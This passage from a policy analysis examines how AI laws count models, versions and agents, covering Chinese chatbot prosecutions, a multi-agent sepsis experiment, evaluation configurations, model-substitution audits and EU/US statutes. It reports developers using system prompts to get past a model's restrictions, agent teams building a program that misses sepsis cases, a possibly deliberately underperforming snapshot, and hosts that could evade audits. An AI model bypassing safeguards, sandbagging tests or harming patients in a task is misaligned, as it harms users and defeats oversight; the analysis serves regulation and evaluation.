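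The paper also considers who might try to defeat each mechanism. It distinguishes the developer that trains a model, the deployer that runs it, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes it or builds a scaffold. The favourable ratings depend on a cooperative deployer and a user with limited skills and resources. No mechanism is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove limits built into the weights. Intermediaries such as cloud companies could check who their customers are, as some researchers have proposed for large training runs. But a training run has one large, identifiable customer, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, and inspecting them intrudes on users' privacy.

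In spring 2026, China's internet regulator and two other government bodies issued implementing opinions on the use and development of agents, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所).

### The AlienChat judgment

Chinese courts have also had to decide who is responsible when one company builds on another's model. In the AlienChat case, two people behind a companion chatbot appealed their convictions. On 3 December 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court changed the offence from making obscene material for profit to making and disseminating it, but left their prison sentences at four years and 18 months (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, Beijing News).

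The developers had connected their app to an overseas language model without the required security assessment or registration, according to Yicai's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. They used system prompts to get past the model's restrictions, and the first court focused on this conduct. The app had over 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid a total of 3.63 million yuan, according to 扬子晚报 (Yangtse Evening Post)'s *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). Examiners sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 of them, or 29 percent, as obscene.

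The appeal depended partly on what the prompts had contributed. 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report, quotes a defence lawyer who asked the court to allow an experiment on how the prompts affected the output. Running the same model with and without the prompts would have directly tested how much the developers' system added. At the second hearing, in May, an expert chosen by the court testified mainly on whether the language model had obvious defects.

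The change of offence reflects a long disagreement over how to describe the developers' role. Prosecutors originally charged them with disseminating obscene material, the first court convicted them of making it, and the appeal court convicted them of both. A conviction for making the material treats the system's builder as a source of the text, even though another company's model generated every word. None of the newspaper reports on the judgment gives the appeal court's reasons, so it is unclear how much weight the judges gave to the prompts.

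The reasoning is clearer in a second case. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a Legal Daily report, describes six people in Zhejiang province who built a service for sexual chat and images on an existing model. A court in Yuyao sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed. The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within the technical framework the defendants had built, which gave the defendants substantive control over the output. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, explained that the model had built-in safety filters and was not itself a criminal tool.

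Zhu also said that the defendants had "trained" the model into such a tool. The methods in the report are mainly rewritten system prompts, character descriptions and an added image function, none of which is training in the technical sense. The court could deal with what the defendants had done under criminal law without deciding whether they had created a new model.

The Yuyao court's reasoning supports Sun and colleagues' view that the system's developer, not the underlying model, was at fault in the AlienChat case. But in both cases people deliberately removed restrictions to sell prohibited material, so the cases offer less guidance on an agent builder who combines a capable model with useful tools and causes harm by accident.

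### Teams of agents

Such accidents can happen even when every part of a system has passed its tests. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran on the same model, so the weights stayed the same while the organisation of the agents changed. They repeated the experiments with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They received 400 artificial patient records for training, and the experimenters tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases. The business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. The agents couldn't meet both goals, because a $1,000 average allows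 treatment for only 14 of the 100 patients, so even a perfect program would catch just half the cases. Catching 95 percent would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

The single agent did all the work. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent. The coding agents could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and measured the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, this share was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

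A second task gave almost the opposite ranking. The agents built a program to recommend news articles, with the goals of limiting misinformation and attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between single agents and teams, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicts how much less safe a team will be than a single agent on another task. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent, but most of the other models showed smaller gaps.

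Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. Each coder's instructions covered one module, so no agent was assigned to handle a failure of the whole program.

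They then compared each arrangement with the ordinary team, averaging over the five models, before and after adjusting for these three behaviours. If the behaviours explain an improvement, it should shrink after the adjustment.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | After adjusting for testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
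| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Appointing one made the team about as safe as a single agent, mostly by restoring the missing checks. The written specification seems instead to have made the agents more cautious within their own modules. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and the benefit of the group chat could be due to chance.

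This explanation is plausible, but the adjustment cannot prove it. The model that read the records was given each run's outcome in advance, which could have influenced its notes, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The study also covers only one developer's models and two programming tasks designed to make safety and business goals conflict. Still, it shows that a result for one agent can poorly predict the result for nine agents with the same weights.

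The sepsis team counts as one model and one system, however many agents it has. The agents share a single set of weights, so adding agents doesn't increase training compute. If the program they build calls Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify patients, which the experiment allowed, the finished product uses a second model. A regulator who treated the team as nine copies of a tested agent would count the models correctly but misjudge the team's safety.

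### Should a scaffold create a new regulated unit?

The European Commission treats some of those who modify a model as providers, partly because the original provider can't foresee the effects of a very large change. A provider is no more able to foresee that a customer will run nine agents with no one responsible for the whole result, or use 1,000 times the usual compute on one task.

But treating every such agent as a new model would be unworkable. At Ord's exchange rate, a builder would reach the equivalent of the one-third limit by using 1.5 times as much inference compute. Almost any agent does that, as does a user who chooses a higher reasoning setting. Scaffolds are also easy to change. Srinivasan and colleagues tested each model in 15 main arrangements on the sepsis task, and some arrangements differed only in a few sentences of instructions. If each arrangement counted as a new model,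 their five models would count as 75.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have taken a middle course, leaving the original developer with some responsibility for agents built on its model. This approach makes sense when the developer also runs the agent or can see how customers use it. It fits the AlienChat case poorly, because the people who wrote the prompts and ran the app had far more control over the result than the foreign company that trained the model.

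A better rule would leave the number of models unchanged and give the agent's builder duties for the system in limited cases. One such case could be when the builder goes well beyond the conditions in which the provider tested the model. For example, the provider might publish test results for a single agent with a web browser and up to 100,000 tokens per task. A company that sells a team of agents with access to bank accounts and 10 million tokens per task would then have to test that combination and report serious incidents, but a company that only adds a calculator would not. The builder's duties could cover only what it has added, just as the Commission limits a modifier's documentation to its own changes.

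This rule would require providers to describe their test conditions in enough detail for builders to compare them with their own. Regulators would also have to decide which differences matter, since a few sentences about responsibility had a larger effect in the sepsis experiment than a group chat did. When one company makes both the model and the agent, it can test the two together, and in the EU the AI Office normally supervises both. The rule would do little about someone who downloads a model's weights and builds an agent for private use. Nobody else may know the agent exists, so the only safety tests it gets may be those the provider ran before releasing the weights.

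## Which version does a safety evaluation cover?

A safety test runs on one configuration of a model. A configuration consists of a snapshot of the weights, the numerical precision at which the host stores them, the system prompt, any safety filters, the tools and scaffold, and a setting for how long the model may reason. Changing any of these can change the result. Under the European Commission's lifecycle rule, hundreds of configurations can count legally as one model, and a result for one configuration may be wrong for another.

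### How much do results differ?

Google sells several variants of Gemini 4. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ran two of them, Carbon and Argon, on a test of factual knowledge at their "high" reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 11 percent for Carbon and 4 percent for Argon. This rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, and Argon answered 48 percent correctly. The table converts these figures into answers per 1,000 questions.

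| Variant | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 |

Carbon gives more right answers than Argon, but also about twice as many wrong ones. Someone who picked "Gemini 4" for a medical information service because of the 4 percent figure would need to know that the figure is for Argon. The press can also confuse the variants. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) described Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate, although Argon had the lower rate.

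Updates can have larger effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Reasoning effort seems to matter less for general ability, at least at the higher settings. GPT-5.5 scores 60 at extra-high effort, 59 at high and 57 at medium in lmlearning.cn's copy of Artificial Analysis's May 2026 ranking, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*. Those scores don't measure refusals, which could change more or less than ability does.

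An agent's score measures the model together with its scaffold. On a coding index, Artificial Analysis gave Carbon a score of 59 in Google's Antigravity tool and Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 62 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The models also ran at different effort settings, so the three-point gap could come from the models, the tools or the settings.

Safeguards matter most when a test measures dangerous abilities. Google reported that Carbon scored 54.8 percent on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a page on a software directory, notes that Google ran the model without guardrails. That is the right setup for estimating what a thief could do with the weights, or what a user could do after getting past the filters, but the score doesn't measure how often the public product would help with an attack.

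Finally, the test itself can change. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon 53 points on its general index in September. Argon scored 50 a month later on a new version of the index. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the model that grades some answers, and most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7. Comparing an old result for one variant with a new result for another can therefore show a difference caused by the change in the test.

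### Testing one version and releasing another

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an experimental chat version had reached second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and did not release it. When LMArena tested the weights that people could download, they came 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to please voters.

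Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. LMArena's rules let companies do this and publish only the best result. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis, but publishing only the best of many results can make safety tests misleading too. Suppose a company tests 27 variants on 500 harmful prompts each, and every variant has a true failure rate of 1 percent. A typical variant will fail about five times, but there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of the 27 will fail no more than once, for an apparent failure rate of 0.2 percent or less. If the company publishes only that result, the model will look at least five times safer than it is, even if the company releases the same variant it tested.

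Some developers openly apply one configuration's results to another. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a model that customers can run as a single agent or as several. xAI ran its evaluations in single-agent mode unless the card specifies otherwise, so users of the multi-agent mode must rely mostly on single-agent results. OpenAI made a similar choice with gpt-5-thinking-pro. Assuming that results carry over is riskier for a team of agents, as Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment showed.

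A staged release can also mean that the tested product differs from the public one. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google first offered Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders on 28 October 2026, while it gathered feedback and worked on the guardrails. Artificial Analysis published its results the same day. Developers and consumers got access on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). New guardrails would probably have little effect on a test of factual knowledge, but an October test of harmful requests could have covered safeguards that the public never encountered.

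Outside evaluators face the same problem, because they often have to start before a model is finished. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, received an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about a week before the model's release in February 2025. A checkpoint is a snapshot of a model partway through training, and the developer may change what the model can do and what it refuses to do before release. Some developers avoid this mismatch. An entry in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of an index of companies' safety practices, notes that a company's final rounds of testing used the version it released.

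### Can outsiders detect a substituted model?

Anyone can host an open-weight model, so a customer who requests one by name depends on the host to run the version that evaluators tested. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, examined hosts of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Of the 36 services with complete checks, ten stored the weights at roughly 4-bit precision, added their own system prompt or ignored the customer's requested temperature. These practices are not necessarily dishonest, but results from testing the original model might not apply to those ten services.

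A dishonest host could go further and send some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a way to detect this. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the claimed model many times on the same prompt, scores all the answers, and finds where the host's answer ranks among them. If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly.

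The difficulty is that honest hosts also change the text. They choose different temperatures, or apply penalties that discourage repetition, usually without documenting it. When the *API-TAIL* researchers adjusted the rank test and another older method to tolerate such settings, neither detected a host that replaced 10 percent of short answers, even after 200 requests. Their own method works in four steps:

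1. The auditor sends 200 varied prompts to the host and feeds the answers through a trusted copy of the claimed model, which assigns a probability to every token.
2. The auditor calculates how surprising each answer is, compared with what the claimed model would typically write.
3. The auditor finds the single temperature at which the scores for the whole batch are closest to zero on average. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which shift all the answers together.
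4. The auditor counts the answers that still look very surprising, and flags the host if there are more of them than honest settings would produce.

The score for each answer is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where s is a token's surprisal (minus the logarithm of its probability), H is the surprisal that the claimed model would be expected to produce at that point, and σ² is the variance. The sums cover all the tokens in the answer. Suppose the expected total for an answer is 100, with a standard deviation of 12, and the actual total is 140. Then z is 40/12, or about 3.3. The method counts answers above 3.

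The researchers collected real answers from hosts and mixed them in known proportions to simulate cheating. The table gives the chance of detecting, with 200 requests, a host that replaces 10 percent of its answers. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and were generated at a fixed temperature, while longer ones had up to 400 tokens and used the host's default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
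|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own service | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts sibling | 89% | 100% |

False alarms were rare. The highest rate among 26 honest services with ordinary settings was 6.9 percent. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took between two and eight minutes on one graphics processor, so a regulator or a customer could easily repeat it every week.

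The method did poorly only when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. This matters for safety evaluations because a host that is slow to update would still be running that release. With longer answers from the developer's own service, the method had only a 7 percent chance of detecting the old model even when it wrote a quarter of the answers. The method did far better with the same old model on another host, which suggests that a host's settings can hide a substitution as well as make it look as if one has happened. Since the researchers built the mixtures themselves, the results don't show how many hosts cheat.

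*API-TAIL* treats some changes in precision as honest. A host that passes is therefore probably running the right model, though perhaps not at the precision that the evaluator tested. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to detect such changes, including a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit weights in a small Qwen model. How easily an auditor can detect the switch depends on the model and on the prompts. The number of requests needed is

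m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of missing the change, ε is the share of requests that receive the altered copy, and q is the chance that one answer from that copy reveals the change. If δ is 5 percent, ε is 10 percent and q is 20 percent, the auditor needs about 150 requests. If q is 2 percent, the number rises to 1,500.

A host that recognises test prompts could also defeat these audits by answering those prompts with the genuine model while serving a cheaper one to everyone else. The audits also require a trusted copy of the weights, which rules out closed models such as GPT-6 and Claude. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify closed models from the reasoning summaries shown to users. For now, though, customers of closed models mostly rely on the provider to tell them which model it served.

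### When can results carry over under EU rules?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to models with systemic risk and covers versions in more detail than the Act does. Under the chapter, one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A risk assessment must cover all the versions that together create the model's systemic risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. When a provider compares two models, however, "model" means a single version of each.

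The Code also requires providers to put at least as much effort into bringing out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, for example by adjusting the scaffold, the tools and the amount of inference compute. Their tests must match the expected conditions of use, "e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". A provider that plans to sell a coding agent therefore can't rely only on tests of the bare model. The requirement to match expected use covers uses that the provider plans or knows customers make of similar models, so it might not cover an unusual agent built by someone else.

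Providers describe all this in a Model Report to the AI Office. They have to update the report if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools and more inference compute. If providers make such a change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The most capable models also generally need an updated report every six months.

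A provider can avoid some of this work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through a full assessment or been on the market before the Code's publication, and the provider must know it well. The new model qualifies, for a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
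- The model scores no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks of general and risk-related abilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in abilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies needs neither independent outside evaluators for that risk nor a published summary of its Model Report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and puts similar safeguards on Sonnet and Haiku, it has little left to do for those two models.

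This is a reasonable rule for capabilities. If Opus can't help a novice make a biological weapon, a smaller sibling with lower scores on every relevant test almost certainly can't either. The inference is much weaker for behaviour. OpenAI's Luna, for example, was less safe than the larger Sol on requests about non-violent crime. The Code requires benchmark scores only for capabilities, and its rule for tendencies and safeguards is based on known and foreseeable differences. A provider that hasn't tested a sibling's refusals will know of fewer differences than one that has. The required wide safety margin for uncertainty partly makes up for this, but a short test of each version's refusals would be better.

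The rule does limit gradual drift. A model that skipped parts of the assessment probably can't serve as the next reference, because a reference released after the Code must have completed the full process. Without this restriction, a provider could compare each new model with the one before it, and ten "minor" gains might add up to a large one. If a reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows it is dangerous, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

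### When do developers test again?

Developers' own policies also determine when a new version needs new tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risks. To check for such improvements, Google compares checkpoints after rounds of post-training, using facts such as their size and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run shortened versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

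Google's rule is narrower than the Code's. A large improvement is not enough to trigger it if Google still considers the risks acceptable, and a version with the same abilities but weaker refusals would not meet the first condition. Google may find such problems in other ways, because it assesses safeguards separately and tries to include suitable scaffolds and inference compute in its capability tests.

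Earlier policies from two other developers used different triggers. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better training methods) of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covered distilled models and small updates if their abilities increased unexpectedly, as well as changes in how OpenAI offered a model, such as releasing its weights. An outsider with the right data could check a fourfold increase in compute more easily than a "material" one. But a fixed multiple misses changes that take little compute, such as fine-tuning that removes safeguards.

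The public can't always tell how a developer has applied its policy. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and outside testing for that variant in detail. A second variant, Carbon, followed within a month and scored nine points higher on Artificial Analysis's index, and Artificial Analysis reported on a third, Neon, on 18 November. Five days later, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon or Neon. Google may well have assessed both, and TrustList reports that Carbon went through a voluntary US government process for testing models before release. But customers using Carbon or Neon could not have learned from that page whether Argon's results were meant to apply to their model.

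Under the Code's test, Carbon would probably be too capable to count as "similarly safe or safer" than Argon. Neon would have a better chance of qualifying if it were compared with Carbon, because Artificial Analysis found only a small gain between them. It would also need suitable scores on tests for each risk.

A single model card can also cover successive versions of a model. According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), Google may update its cards as a model is "improved or revised". Unless each edition identifies the snapshot it describes, two people can cite the same card but mean different weights.

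### How many versions should a provider test?

Suppose a provider offers three snapshots, each at two levels of precision, with four reasoning settings, three sets of tools, two system prompts and two filter settings. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 288 configurations. Artificial Analysis reports an average cost of $7.76 per task for Carbon on its index. At that price, running 1,000 automated tasks on each configuration would cost about $2.2 million, which a leading developer could afford.

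The time of human experts is a much tighter limit. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations of systemic risks. One team that spent 20 days on each of the 288 configurations would need 5,760 working days, or about 23 years. Even one evaluation per release is hard at the current pace, since only 15 working days passed between Google's announcement of Carbon and the arrival of Neon. Evaluators can work on several models at once or start earlier, but starting earlier means testing an unfinished version.

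Testing one version per family takes less work than testing them all, but it relies on the assumption that the other versions are as safe as the one tested. A short comparison may not be enough to check this. Suppose the tested version fails on 0.5 percent of harmful prompts and its sibling on 1 percent. An evaluator would need about 4,700 prompts for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 200 prompts each, the versions would be expected to fail once and twice, respectively, and a provider could easily conclude that they are equally safe.

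A sensible compromise is to test capabilities and safeguards differently. For capabilities, experts can concentrate on the most dangerous plausible combination, usually the strongest snapshot with the highest reasoning setting, the best tools and no filters. If that combination can't do something dangerous, weaker ones probably can't either. Safeguard tests on the flagship don't cover other models in this way, because a small fallback model may refuse less reliably. The provider should therefore run automated refusal tests on every snapshot that users can reach, with its deployed filters and prompts, and add expert testing where the results differ.

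This would leave some gaps. Two settings that each pass alone could fail when combined, and the strongest snapshot might underperform in a test, deliberately or by accident. Random checks of the remaining configurations would catch some of these failures with little extra work.

### What should an evaluation report record?

A reader can tell whether a result applies to a product only if both the evaluator and the provider describe the configuration precisely. The table lists what a report would need to record, using an invented model as an example.

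| Item | What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Snapshot name and a hash | Model X, snapshot of 3 October, with its hash |
| Precision and sampling | How the host stores the weights and chooses tokens | 8-bit weights, temperature 1.0, no repetition penalty |
| System prompt | Full text, or a version number and a hash | Default chat prompt, version 12 |
| Safeguards | Filters, their versions and any fallback model | Input and output filters on; Model Y answers flagged requests |
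| Tools and scaffold | Tools, number of agents and limits | Web search, one agent, 100,000 tokens per task |
| Reasoning effort | Setting and any limit on length | High |
| Test | Version, grader, number of prompts and dates | Version 2.1, 5,000 prompts, 5 to 9 October |
| Selection | Number of variants tested, including unpublished ones | Four tested, all results reported |
| Coverage | Products, settings and dates to which the provider applies the result | Paid chat plan, from 12 October |

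A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so two people can check whether they have the same weights by comparing hashes.

If every entry matches what a customer received, the result applies directly. If the precision or the system prompt differs, the provider could still rely on the result, but the report should identify the difference and include evidence that it doesn't matter. The provider would also need a dated log of changes to each product. Without one, an evaluator's description of the October configuration would be little help to someone investigating a December incident.

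The Code already requires much of this. A Model Report must describe the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ, include the system prompt, and compare test scores across versions and settings. Providers send the report to the AI Office almost entirely unredacted, but publish at most a summary. Keeping some details private makes sense, because an exact description of the filters could help people get around them. Providers could publish snapshot names, reasoning settings and the number of variants tested without that risk.

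Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and check the hash, although this doesn't prove that a particular host runs those files. If the model is closed, only someone with access to the provider's servers can compare the hash with the weights in use. In the EU, the Commission can demand that access when it evaluates a model.

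## How many regulated models does one product family contain under each law?

An invented product family shows how all of these rules apply at once. Company A trains a large mixture-of-experts model, makes a quantised copy of it and distils a small student from it. Company B fine-tunes the large model and releases the result. Company C sells an agent with a router that sends each request to either the large model or the student.

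| Item | Made by | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | A | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Quantised copy of the large model | A | Almost nothing beyond the large model's own |
| Student | A | 9 × 10^23 FLOP for its own training run, 8.9 × 10^24 by the EU's cumulative count |
| Fine-tuned model | B | 10^25 FLOP (5 percent) on top of the large model's 2 × 10^26 |
| Agent | C | None, apart from a tiny amount for the router |

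Company A publishes the weights of its three models. It earns $1 billion a year and has spent $3 billion on AI development over the past three years. B and C are small firms, and all three companies do business in the EU, California and New York.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the family most likely contains two regulated models, and A is the provider of both. The large model is far above the systemic-risk threshold, and its quantised copy belongs to the same lifecycle. The student has new weights and a large training run of its own, so it is probably a separate, ordinary general-purpose model. If the European Commission treated the student as part of the large model's lifecycle, the family would contain only one model, and the stricter systemic-risk duties would also apply to the student.

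If A had discarded slightly more of the text that the large model wrote for the student, the student would be a second systemic-risk model.

B added much less than a third of the original compute, so it does not become a provider, even though its fine-tuning used 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for an entire systemic-risk model. A company that used slightly more compute than this to train its own model would have to evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents, but B has none of these duties. A should consider the effects of foreseeable fine-tuning, but it may never see B's fine-tuned model.

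B's obligations also depend on what A discloses. If B cannot know or estimate the original training compute, its limit falls to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. B has used three times that amount, so it would be the provider of another systemic-risk model. Anyone can work out the number of parameters from A's published files, but not the number of training tokens. A could therefore make B more likely to face the stricter rules by keeping the token count secret.

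C normally has no duties as a model provider, but A's licence could change this. Suppose A supplied its models only outside the EU and clearly ruled out their use in the EU. If C built both models into an agent and sold it in the EU, C would become their provider under the European Commission's guidelines. The family would still have two regulated models, but C would have to document and assess a systemic-risk model that it had not trained, probably without access to A's training records.

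### California and New York

Three sets of weights in the family meet California's definition of a frontier model: the large model, the quantised copy and B's fine-tuned model. Each took more than 10^26 operations if the original training run counts towards its total. The student does not meet the definition on the most natural reading, because its own run took less than 1 percent of that amount.

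It is harder to decide whether these are three models or one. The definition that Counsel Stack reproduces refers to changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", which suggests the result is a different model. But California's reporting rule also covers a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", which suggests one model with several versions. A regulator could even count five models by adding the large model's training compute to the student's and treating C's agent as a "machine-based system", but both steps are a stretch.

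The choice makes little difference to A, which must publish a transparency report for the large model and perhaps another for the quantised copy. It also makes little difference to B, because B has used only a tenth of the compute threshold. On a literal reading, B's model is a frontier model that has no frontier developer.

New York's amended act gives the same counts, but it could treat developers who work together as one. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", a clause that California's definitions lack. If A and B had planned the fine-tuning together, New York could treat them as one developer that had used 2.1 × 10^26 operations. The clause would not apply if B had only downloaded the weights.

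New York also gives developers less time to report incidents. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" within 72 hours of learning enough about it, while California allows 15 days. Suppose C's agent carries out a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. If the agent used the large model, A would have to report the attack once it learned of it, but if the agent used the student, nobody would have to report it. If the agent used B's model, A could argue that the incident did not pertain to its own model, and a report might have to come from a victim, since both states also accept reports from the public.

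New York's original text would have produced nearly the same result, even though it had a distillation clause. At $2 per processor-hour, training the large model cost about $225 million, more than the $100 million minimum. The student's final run cost too little for the distillation clause to apply. B's own work on its fine-tuned model cost $11 million, so that model is a frontier model only if its "final training run" includes the original training, which brings the total to about $236 million. B would have had no duties in either case, because it had not spent $100 million on training frontier models. C would have had none either, because the original act did not regulate deployers as a separate class, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes.

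### A federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would create a national version of the California definition. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The news site Transformer reported a revised version in December, so these results apply only to the July text.

The bill gives "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" the same definition, so it draws no line between a model and a system. The same three sets of weights exceed its threshold of 10^26 operations. B would have more trouble avoiding duties under the bill than under California's law. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used". The bill omits those words and covers any entity that has trained a frontier model using enough computing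 power. B has trained a frontier model, and the computing power behind it includes A's original run. B could still argue that only the computing power it used itself should count.

A's revenue and spending make it a "large frontier developer" under the bill. A would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. B would be in the lowest tier, with fewer duties. Each higher tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors.

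Unusually, the bill defines a "substantial modification" by how a developer deploys a model, not by how much the weights have changed. For example, releasing the weights, adding a feature or enabling a new way to fine-tune the model counts if it makes a new risk assessment necessary. If A sold access to the large model and published the weights a month later, it might have to make two disclosures about identical weights. C's agent adds features too, but C is not a frontier developer. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set criteria for substantial modifications, whereas California leaves the criteria to developers.

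### The results

| Law | Regulated models on the most natural reading | Other readings | Who has duties | Left without a responsible developer | Counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2: the large model with its quantised copy, and the student | 1 if the student belongs to the large model; one more in either case if B can't know or estimate A's compute | A for both | B's fine-tuned model, except for effects A can foresee | Nothing, unless B becomes a provider; then the original training counts towards two models |
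| California SB 53 | 3: the large model, the quantised copy and B's model | 1 if all are versions of one model; up to 5 with the student and the agent | A for its two | B's model | The original training, towards three sets of weights |
| New York, amended | 3, as in California | As in California | A for its two; A and B jointly if they acted in concert | B's model, unless they acted in concert | As in California |
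| New York, original | 3, as in California | 2 if only B's own run counts towards its model's cost | A for its two | B's model, if it is a frontier model | The original training, towards two or three sets of weights |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 3, as in California | As in California | A for its two, and possibly B for its own | B's model, if B is not a frontier developer | The original training; possibly disclosures about identical weights |

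As usually read, no law in the table gives C the duties of a model developer, although the EU's separate rules for AI systems may apply to the agent. The student model has a responsible developer only in the EU.

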